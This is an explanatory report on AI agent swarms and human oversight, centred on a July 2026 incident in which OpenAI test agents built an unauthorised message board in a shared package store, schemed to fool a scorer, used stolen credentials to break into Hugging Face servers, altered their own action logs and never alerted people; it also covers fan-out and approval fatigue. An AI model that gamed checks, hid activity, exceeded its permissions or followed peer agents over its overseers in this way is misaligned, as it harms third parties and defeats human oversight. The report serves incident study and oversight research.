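| Separate worlds | Work alone, with 100 agents in 100 worlds |

In Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), an agent built a device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied the device's program, raised the setting to 0.50, and installed it on a new device to compare the two. They had improved a design together without exchanging messages. Most reuse began with an agent observing an existing device, not with a message.

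The researchers then removed all the agents and exposed the devices to more disasters. Devices from the shared world without explicit culture scored 0.0446 on average for the services they kept running. The separate worlds scored 0.0356, even though the researchers had picked the best result from the 100 worlds for each measure. However, agents working alone remained competitive at producing the single best device. Downes (2026) quotes the paper as calling the overall result a "bounded form of swarm advantage".

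Some agents became explorers, others stayed near the devices to build and maintain them, and many switched between these roles. Testing one agent in an empty world could not have shown whether it would become a maintainer, because there would have been nothing to maintain. The closest real-world equivalent to SwarmWorld is a group of programmers who share a code repository. SwarmWorld is a simulation with a fixed set of actions, but the simulator determines whether a device works, so the agents can't succeed just by agreeing that it does.

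Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. Ants do it when they follow scent trails left by other ants. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists equivalents of these trails for language-model agents, including shared documents, code repositories and task queues. Companies set these up so that agents can use each other's work, but anything one agent can write and another can read may also carry instructions.

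Agents can coordinate through shared storage even if nobody tells them to collaborate or mentions that others can read it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes experiments showing this in groups of four, in which two agents each held half of a calculation and two had tasks they could finish alone. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluations turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, and some adopted goals from one another.

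A company can close such a channel only by giving each agent its own copy of the storage or read-only access, but either measure also prevents the agents from building on each other's work. The problem is harder with robots because they share a floor. In the auction example, a pallet made A and B swap jobs. If another robot had left the pallet there, that robot would have reassigned both of them without sending anything that a message filter could catch.

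### Large groups that get in their own way

Large groups of agents do not necessarily coordinate well. Researchers from the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that zombies killed many of the agents on the first night and that the group abandoned many of its more ambitious plans. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to put one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. The researchers said this felt similar to what they had seen from coding agents.

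This case is weak evidence about the effect of group size because the report mentions no smaller group that attempted the same job. Silo-Bench gives better evidence. It is a set of tasks that agents can solve only by combining what each of them knows. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) summarises the results of more than 1,600 runs. The agents communicated actively but often failed to turn their messages into a correct joint answer. On the hardest tasks, groups of 50 or more never succeeded.

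Better communication solves only part of the problem. In *AgentWorld* (2026), teams completed 52% of their tasks under normal conditions and 60% when one agent could read every message and coordinate the rest. The paper attributes much of the remaining 40% failure rate to the difficulty of planning far ahead and allocating resources. Some of that difficulty might also appear when testing a single agent, so some team failures may not come from poor teamwork.

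These results are consistent with De Marzo's, in which 1,000 agents agreed on a letter. An agent needs only the current tally to join a majority, but in a colony it has to know what its neighbours are doing and do something different. A large group may therefore agree quickly on a poor plan and then carry it out badly.

### Choosing what to test

Testing agents individually is still worthwhile because it can establish whether each one has the skills for its role, follows instructions and respects its permissions when nobody influences it. An agent that fails this test does not belong in the pool. A second test can present the same agent with made-up team-mates who disagree with it, claim to be experts or have left a faulty file in a shared folder. This test takes little effort and predicts fairly well whether the agent will follow a majority.

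Only tests of a whole team can show whether information reaches the members who need it, what roles they take on, and whether the team recovers after a disruptive member leaves. City St George's stresses that testers should try a range of group sizes, since behaviour can change qualitatively as a group grows. They should also start the group from different positions, because two groups with identical members can end up in opposite states.

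But such tests can't cover every team that machines might form. Testing each of the warehouse's 11,880 possible rosters for an hour would take 495 days without a break. The warehouse could test every pair of its twelve robots in 66 hours, but would miss behavior that appears only in groups of four. A self-recruited team can also include an agent that didn't exist when the tests were run. Some testing of these teams has to happen while they work, which requires a person or a runtime monitor to watch the group as well as its members.

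## What happened when AI agents formed a team that nobody had asked for?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. It intended each agent to work alone. Instead, about 1,200 of them found one another, divided up work and made rules for cooperating. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had chosen the members, the coordinators or the target.

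The main accounts are METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a technical report by OpenAI, both published on the same day in August. METR evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' messages and transcripts at OpenAI's offices. The transcripts include each agent's chain of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem. Claims about what the agents wanted or believed rest mostly on that text, which may not reveal everything that influenced an action.

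### A test with unsolvable tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

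From 7 July, researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Many of the tasks unintentionally had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 tasks, or 22%. OpenAI's figure may be lower because a model can sometimes get the flag by another route. An agent given an impossible task could give up or look for a way to cheat, and the persistent model rarely gave up.

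The sandboxes shared one thing, the package store from which all the agents installed software. The agents could see traces of each other's downloads there, and the permissions they needed to install packages also let them leave short notes.

### From one request for help to 1,200 participants

Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. The agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after the task, had noticed that others were using the store, so it left a note asking for ideas. The note started a new message board, which soon overtook one that had already been running for about five hours.

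Three hours after the first note, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many more joined as researchers launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. The team could grow this fast only because software is easy to copy. Nobody can launch thousands of robots in an evening, though robots that share a workspace might also leave each other traces.

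New agents joined without being invited. An agent that was stuck searched the store, found the notes and usually understood them at once, although they were extremely terse. METR suggests this was because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. One reacted with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The founder didn't realise that its own note had started the messaging, and concluded that many agents had discovered it at the same time.

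This was a self-recruited team, like the sales manager's, but each agent decided for itself to join instead of being picked by another agent. No coordinator kept a complete roster that a person could have approved or rejected.

Most of the agents in the test never took part. According to OpenAI, agents with harder tasks and more room to reason were more likely to take part, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved. Testing the same agents on solvable tasks might not have revealed a team.

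Within hours, the participants had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it and received a perfect score. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for not using the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI never ran one. The mistake was hard to correct because an agent normally stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it couldn't tell the others what had happened.

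### A coordinator, recruiters and rules

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over the research. The new agent wrote that it should find a way to delegate rather than "own everything", and became the chief coordinator.

METR estimates that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took over. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, just as a winning bidder can subcontract in the contract net. Of 30 agent runs that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be between 17% and 48%.

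An overseer who had found this agent and read everything it wrote would still have missed about nine in ten assignments. Shutting it down might have slowed the team, but other agents were already assigning work.

Most of the coordinator's projects aimed to make a calculated flag look as if an agent had earned it. Some needed experiments that could ruin the task of any agent that volunteered to run them. The coordinator therefore appointed long-running agents to look for others with little budget left and urge them to take the risk.

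One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. The recruiter replied that the agent had already spoiled its own chances by seeing the flag, but the result could "save hundreds". The agent wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget, but that it would be fair to go ahead. It appears to have decided to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it did. Another volunteer announced a risky experiment and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, agents were warning each other not to repeat it.

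These agents were prepared to fail the tasks OpenAI had given them for the benefit of a group it had not created.

The agents also developed rules for using shared files and tools. Each important file had an "owner", and other agents could post HOLD, STOP or VETO to prevent a change. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked up how the team had handled a similar case and announced a countdown. When it received no veto, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

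The rules didn't always work. One agent posted a risky proposal, allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, and treated the silence as consent. Another found that somebody had changed its files despite a HOLD, and rushed to change them back. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Anyone could use any name on the board, so some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one of them seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

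It is unclear how much the organisation helped. METR judges that the team reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent could not have reached alone, partly because a lone agent has no volunteers to experiment on. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied, and METR says the coordination may have been partly a distraction.

### The attack on Hugging Face

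The founder thought records of similar tests might contain useful clues. On 9 July, it found a promising dataset on Hugging Face, but access required the owner's approval. It asked on the board for a way in. The next morning, another agent found working login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and shared them with everyone.

Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. Another agent reproduced the result and posted instructions. The share of active participants working on the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon, a different agent gained the ability to run its own commands on a server and quickly became a coordinator, assigning others to separate "lanes". The earlier chief coordinator assigned some work but didn't lead the attack. By then, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned Hugging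 Face.

Throughout the incident, agents used software flaws and exposed credentials to get past technical barriers. Some also altered parts of the records of their own actions. OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know which one or why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

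### Why the agents joined in

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% quickly joined the attack, although some may have done so only briefly. This figure can't be generalised to all agents, because these had already found an unauthorised channel and spent hours there, mostly among others trying to cheat.

METR also used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

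| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or shared computing resources | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work, or as part of a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program under test | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

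METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, so small differences mean little. Even so, only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and most expected the attack to help with a problem they already had. Blocking orders between agents would probably not have prevented the attack, because news of a useful discovery was enough to make agents join.

The agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged the same limit but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One called the attack malicious and refused to join. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials to explore them.

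The team's own rules sometimes restrained it too. One agent had gained access to an email account, which it found on a computer that the agents had hacked. It asked whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, an attempt to trick a person, and the first agent complied. The agents could recognise an ethical limit and enforce it on each other, but this rarely changed what they did.

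None of the agents alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some reported a problem to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

"Peers doing it" recalls the experiments in which De Marzo and colleagues' agents followed a majority. Conformity may well have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the attack's usefulness. Participation surged when an agent showed that the attack worked, which would have made it more attractive even to an agent that ignored its peers. To distinguish the two effects, an experiment would have to vary how many others were taking part while keeping the attack equally useful.

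### What people knew, and when

People at OpenAI had seen agents use a shared board weeks before Hugging Face was attacked. This timeline combines the two accounts:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent in a training run left a note asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own. | No reported response |
| Around 26 May | Agents reached the internet, partly with information from the notes. | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and some forbidden internet access. |
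| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of the package store. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use made the store unavailable. | Responders found the break-in, rebuilt the store and closed the known gaps. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
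| 8–13 July | Agents built a new board and attacked Hugging Face. | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19–20 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. It found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the company. |
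| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. |

The alert on 19 July came more than eight days after the first successful attack on a Hugging Face server, and about six days after Hugging Face ended the attack. The alert concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had discovered its break-in without OpenAI's help.

On 27 June, the responders were in a fairly strong position to intervene, because they knew that agents were using the package store as a message board and they could have recommended stopping the run. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power and part of the epistemic access they needed. But they don't seem to have had a good idea of what the agents' cooperation could lead to.

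### Why the early signs did not lead to action

OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize that the board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. Two groups of employees had already seen the board, but the information had not reached the people who could have connected the separate events.

OpenAI's explanation is that this kind of behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. Recognising it can take expertise from several teams. The events of June looked to a security engineer like suspicious network activity inside a hacking test, where some of that is normal. A researcher who studies AI behaviour might have been more worried that agents meant to be separate were cooperating, but might not have received the alert.

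OpenAI already monitored models' chains of thought, but it concentrated on employees' use of coding agents rather than on training and testing. It has since begun to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who decides whether to stop a run, which suggests that its earlier procedures left some of this unclear. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

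OpenAI repaired the software in July by removing the shared credential that agents had used, blocking the vulnerable functions, and switching to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the old messages. But agents running on the internal model had been trained while the earlier board existed, and they still tended to look for such a channel. Some found a different way to leave notes only about a day after testing resumed.

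The team's work also outlasted its members. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted its system of signed messages. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found tools and keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access. De Marzo and colleagues had found that a group can keep an opinion after the agents that spread it have gone. This team also left files behind, so stopping every agent would not have been enough unless somebody also cleaned up the store.

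OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It was still reviewing how it handles such incidents when it published its report.

### Where the cooperation came from

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams, using an official tool that lets a model start a few subagents, divide work among them and exchange information. In July OpenAI had not given the agents this tool, and their tasks were unrelated, but they cooperated anyway. OpenAI believes the models had generalised from their training with the tool, where cooperation is useful, to situations where nobody had authorised it.

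Its reviews of past training runs suggest how this could happen. An agent writes a note in shared storage as a memory aid, or to test the system. Another agent finds the note and infers that it is not alone. The two exchange information, which helps them complete their tasks. Training then rewards both the successful result and the behaviour that produced it. Over one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant. Serious cases rose sharply, however, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share.

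This evidence is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the company reports no comparison with a similar model trained without the collaboration tool. Agents in the shared-memory experiments on groups of four also coordinated without being told to, which suggests that the behaviour doesn't depend on this exact history. Researchers told METR's investigators that the models had tended to create improvised boards since at least May, and METR notes reports of similar boards among other companies' agents.

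A second part of the explanation is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as its designers meant. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Such cheating became more common during the training runs behind the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents were still trying to get a passing score, but their method made the score useless as a measurement.

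Because the agents persisted, they had time to find such routes. The longer OpenAI let a model reason, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board. However, the effect of time is hard to separate from the difficulty of the task, because an agent with an impossible task has no natural stopping point.

Finally, agents took on goals from one another. Many arrived with a question about their own task and ended up working on another agent's project. METR notes that the agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions. This would make sense for a model trained to accept work from a coordinator, but testing that idea was outside METR's remit.

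OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that diverted agents from their goals, all at once. That may be true of the attack, but the formation of a team looks less exceptional, since agents had also built boards in May and June. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1% of its original level when OpenAI used the instructions and software that customers get. This does not show that the agents would also have stopped forming teams.

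### How independent was the investigation?

Outsiders wanted details early on. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood were assessing the models' behaviour.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. During the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. They said so in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set of about 1,300. To check this set, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is good evidence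 that OpenAI did not select only the transcripts that suited it.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents sometimes made errors that went unnoticed for a while, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an action was malicious. METR found no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but could not rule it out. It also couldn't question the internal model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

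The investigation's independence is debatable. METR took no payment but received roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates, could remove non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redactions affected its conclusions. It also acknowledges a conflict in its position, because a report that made companies reluctant to invite investigators could leave the public with less information about later incidents. This concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but METR stands by its findings.

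The investigation's limited scope matters at least as much. METR could examine what the agents did and wrote between 26 June and 13 July, but not how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well the company investigated itself. There are therefore two accounts of how the team grew and was organised, and the investigators checked much of the evidence directly. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI to learn how training caused the behaviour and why staff let the June run continue.

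## How many robots or agents can one person oversee?

In July 2026, OpenAI's staff were responsible for tens of thousands of agents at once. Early research on how many machines one person can handle usually involved one operator at a screen and a few robots. It produced a simple formula for fan-out, the number of robots or agents one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance.

### Neglect time and interaction time

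Suppose an operator sends a robot across a yard. It makes good progress for a while, then meets an obstacle or drifts off course. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, plot how well a robot is doing against the time since anyone last paid attention to it, and expect the curve to fall. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot stays above a minimum acceptable level without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Fan-out (FO) is:

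FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a robot's neglect time (NT) is 60 seconds and its interaction time (IT) is 15 seconds, the operator has a minute after helping it before it needs her again. In that minute she can help four others, so her fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. Each robot takes 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20% of her attention. A car needs almost constant attention from its driver, so its neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out is about 1.

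A longer neglect time or a shorter interaction time raises fan-out, but neither is always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) notes that sending one command to many robots reduces the interaction time for each. If a 15-second command serves ten robots, each takes 1.5 seconds of the operator's time and the formula gives a fan-out of 41, but only while all ten need the same command.

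### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that robots need help one after another, but two may need it at once. If the two times vary randomly around the same averages of 60 and 15 seconds (with an exponential distribution, a common assumption in queueing theory), about one of five robots is waiting for the operator at any moment, so she gets about four robots' worth of work. The average wait is 19 seconds, and she is still idle about 20% of the time.

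*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes a test of this trade-off in which one person guided four robots in parallel while they planned how to move objects in cluttered scenes. Twenty scenes could take up to 100 minutes of the person's time one by one, but only 25 minutes in groups of four. When the person guided four robots at once, planning took slightly longer and succeeded less often. The system waited an average of 15 seconds for human input.

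The operator also has to remember what each robot was doing. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into choosing which robot to help, recalling its goal and situation, working out a solution, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part. They expected the first two parts to take longer with more robots. If recalling the situation adds five seconds to the earlier example, IT becomes 20 seconds and fan-out falls from five to four.

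Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they stopped making progress. This consistently gave higher values than actual use, because people redirected robots early when they saw a dead end and often didn't trust them to solve small problems. An operator who steps in early will manage fewer robots than the formula predicts, but may oversee them better.

Measured fan-out varies widely. *Plan or not* (2014) gives a fan-out of 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task for a robot that could plan, and 1.66 for one that couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's users reached a plateau at about eight simulated robots, but it also found tasks with no plateau. A fan-out figure therefore means little unless the task is also given.

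The formula also treats each robot as a separate job. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* warns that dependencies become more complex as a team grows, and one member's error can snowball. Five robots form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. If one robot holds a part while another fastens it, a fault in the first stops both, and the operator has two robots to attend to. In a machine-formed team, the software can also change which robots depend on each other without notifying the operator.

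### One commander and about a hundred robots

Much larger numbers come from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" They studied the programme's final field exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

The robots, small ground rovers and drones, searched the town for printed tags that represented civilians, enemies, explosives and other targets. The commander worked in a separate building and could not see the robots directly, but wore a virtual-reality headset that showed their reported positions in a model of the town.

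The team wrote mission plans in advance, and the commander triggered each stage. Between stages, the commander chose ready-made "tactics", such as surveying a building or cordoning off an area. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares this to an American football quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments. The commander could name the robots for a tactic or let a program called the dispatcher pick nearby ones with the right equipment. The groups chosen by the dispatcher were pool-picked teams. The robots then found their own routes without anyone steering them individually, and drones flew back by themselves when their batteries ran low.

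To estimate workload, the researchers fitted the commander with a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech, and they also measured noise in the room. Neural networks used these readings to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. Every five seconds, the researchers combined the estimates into a score from 0 to 100, counting 60 or more as overload.

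Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3.1%) were in the overload range, but they came in clusters. On 16 November, visitors watched the first 35 minutes of a shift in which the team wanted as many robots as possible moving at once, and 16% of the scores from those 35 minutes showed overload. The longest unbroken spell of overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the commander was dealing with network and software faults, not an unusually large number of moving robots.

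The workload scores are uncertain, so the 3.1% could be too low or too high. The headset couldn't be worn with the researchers' eye tracker, so they filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different task, supervising a single aircraft. The score therefore couldn't rise when the commander had too much to look at. But stress seems to have inflated the physical part of the score by raising heart rate and breathing.

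A lone commander passed 100 robots only when simulated robots were included. On the main days of data collection, the team had between 81 and 93 real robots ready. The simulated robots looked much the same on the display, so they were a reasonable test of attention, but they never got blocked by other robots or failed to launch. In the one shift with 140 real robots, two commanders shared the work. One felt that sharing lowered the workload, while the other felt it raised it, partly because they had to explain any action that might conflict with a colleague's.

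Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety risks, revived "neutralised" drones and told the commander what to do next. For a company with a warehouse and newly trained staff, this is encouraging evidence about the interface, but it doesn't show how many robots each person could oversee.

### Commanding a mission and catching an error

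Adams and colleagues show that one trained person can direct missions on this scale. They did not count the robots' errors or measure what share the commander noticed, so the study can't show that a person would catch every error.

Events on 17 November suggest how hard that would be. In strong wind, the commander launched a mission plan at 13:31, but the display wasn't receiving the robots' positions. Drones of one type began to fall from the sky. Colleagues pressed for a recall, but the commander couldn't order one until the data returned. The attempt to bring that type back began at 13:37. On another occasion, the position data lagged by half a minute or more while the team kept sending out robots.

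The same commander felt "red lined" when unable to trust the dispatcher's choices. In one shift, the dispatcher would assign real and simulated drones to the same tactic. The commander had to pick out only simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the launch area. Selecting robots individually left no attention for the wider mission. The large fan-out therefore depended on letting software choose the team, and it shrank when a person had to check the software's choices.

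The tags also made the robots' job easier, because software can read a printed tag far more reliably than it can recognise a person or a bomb. Adams and colleagues expect that more recognition errors might increase the commander's workload, though nobody has measured by how much.

### When the number of robots changes

Team size can also change during the work, as robots break down or a coordinator recruits more. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how this affects people. They showed 34 participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

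The researchers compared clips that had the same number of drones but followed clips with different numbers. When the number had just fallen by two, people rated their workload the same as or higher than when it had stayed constant. When it had just risen by two, they rated it the same or lower. Accuracy hardly changed. When the number had changed by eight, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases, while the differences in rated workload largely disappeared.

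When a team suddenly grows, its overseer may therefore notice less without feeling that the work has become harder, so asking her whether she can cope may not reveal the problem. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots gradually where possible. Their sample was small, and the task involved only watching. They point out that software can do most such monitoring. An overseer who also has to solve the robots' problems might react differently.

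In a separate experiment, *From One to Many* (2024) found that people rated a task as more difficult when they worked with a larger number of active robots, particularly in longer sessions. Merely seeing inactive robots also seemed to affect people's sense of time. Switching off some of an operator's robots may therefore not have the same effect on her as giving her fewer robots.

### Many learning robots and a few teachers

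If robots learn from the help they receive, the amount of help they need should fall over time. In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), Hoque and colleagues call this arrangement interactive fleet learning. It extends DAgger, the method in which a teacher corrects a robot in situations that it reached by itself, to many robots and a few people:

1. All the robots run the same policy.
2. Software gives each robot a priority score that reflects how much it appears to need help.
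3. The available people take remote control of the robots with the highest scores, while the others carry on alone.
4. The software records what the people do, retrains the policy on it, and sends the new version to every robot.

The rule for prioritizing robots matters most. One version starts with robots that have broken a constraint, such as an arm that has dropped its object. It then moves to robots whose choice of action is uncertain, and finally to those that seem unlikely to reach their goal. A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several copies of a robot's policy and check how much their chosen actions differ.

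Hoque and colleagues judged the rules by "return on human effort", the fleet's performance relative to the human help it uses. In simulations with 100 robots, their rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. They also ran a physical test in which two people remotely helped four robot arms push blocks. The choice of which robot to help matters, although 8.8 is the largest advantage they found, not the average.

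The method's weakness is that a robot may not detect that it is failing. Copies of a policy trained on the same demonstrations can all choose the same wrong action, which makes the policy look certain. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that is doing well by its own measure because it is approaching its target quickly, but it is heading into a dead end and will have to turn back. In the laptop test by Nguyen and colleagues, one policy usually left the lid almost closed, and a robot that counted this as finished would never ask for help.

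Suppose each of 100 robots fails once an hour, and the priority rule detects 90% of the failures. Ten failures an hour then go unnoticed, because people are attending to the robots the rule flagged. These failures produce no corrections, so the policy doesn't learn from them. If the robots share a policy, one person's bad correction can also affect the whole fleet.

### Approving what software agents do

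Fan-out applies less neatly to software agents, because an overseer can't check on them at a glance. She has to read what they did, and the longer she leaves them, the more there is to read. Suppose four minutes of an agent's work take one minute to review. An hour of neglect then requires 15 minutes of review, for a fan-out of five. Four hours of neglect require an hour of review, so the fan-out is still five. Letting agents work longer on their own doesn't raise fan-out unless each minute of their work takes less time to review.

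Reviews often get shorter, but not always for a good reason. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes between requests for approval, and a careful check takes two minutes. By the formula, one person can then supervise six agents. If she instead clicks "approve" after five seconds, the formula gives 121. Interaction time measures only how long she spends, so the result can be high whether she reviews efficiently or doesn't review at all.

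Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, makes overseers more likely to do only a short check. They may accept a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Repeated requests add to this by causing approval fatigue. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one is harmful, checking each for 30 seconds takes 100 minutes to find it. After a few weeks of mostly harmless requests, skipping the check will seem sensible.

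Anthropic's usage data only partly match this pattern, because experienced users of Claude Code relied more on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more often. Measuring approval fatigue would require knowing how carefully people read the requests they still approved by hand, which the data don't show.

### The argument of *The Oversight Fallacy*

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, is the most direct challenge to relying on such approvals. Passi and Singh argue that placing a person in the loop doesn't by itself produce oversight. They studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks.

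Passi and Singh start from the premise that a person who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to pursue that goal. The agent has to turn the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can make errors at both steps. To deal with these errors, a person needs to know what the agent can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control what it may do, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three. They find that the companies building agents concentrate on intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

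In one of their cases, somebody checking only the final number would have approved a faulty analysis. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly's data to represent all of them, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same method could have given a wrong answer with different flies.

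Passi and Singh examine three ways to oversee an agent, each with its own difficulty:

- Auditing after the work can reconstruct what happened, but the records are long and scattered. In one example, five agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents.
- Monitoring during the work leaves time to intervene, but the person has to interpret the same flood of information while it is still changing.
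- Steering beforehand, with instructions and permissions, can prevent known problems. However, a user who spells out every detail may do much of the work she wanted to delegate.

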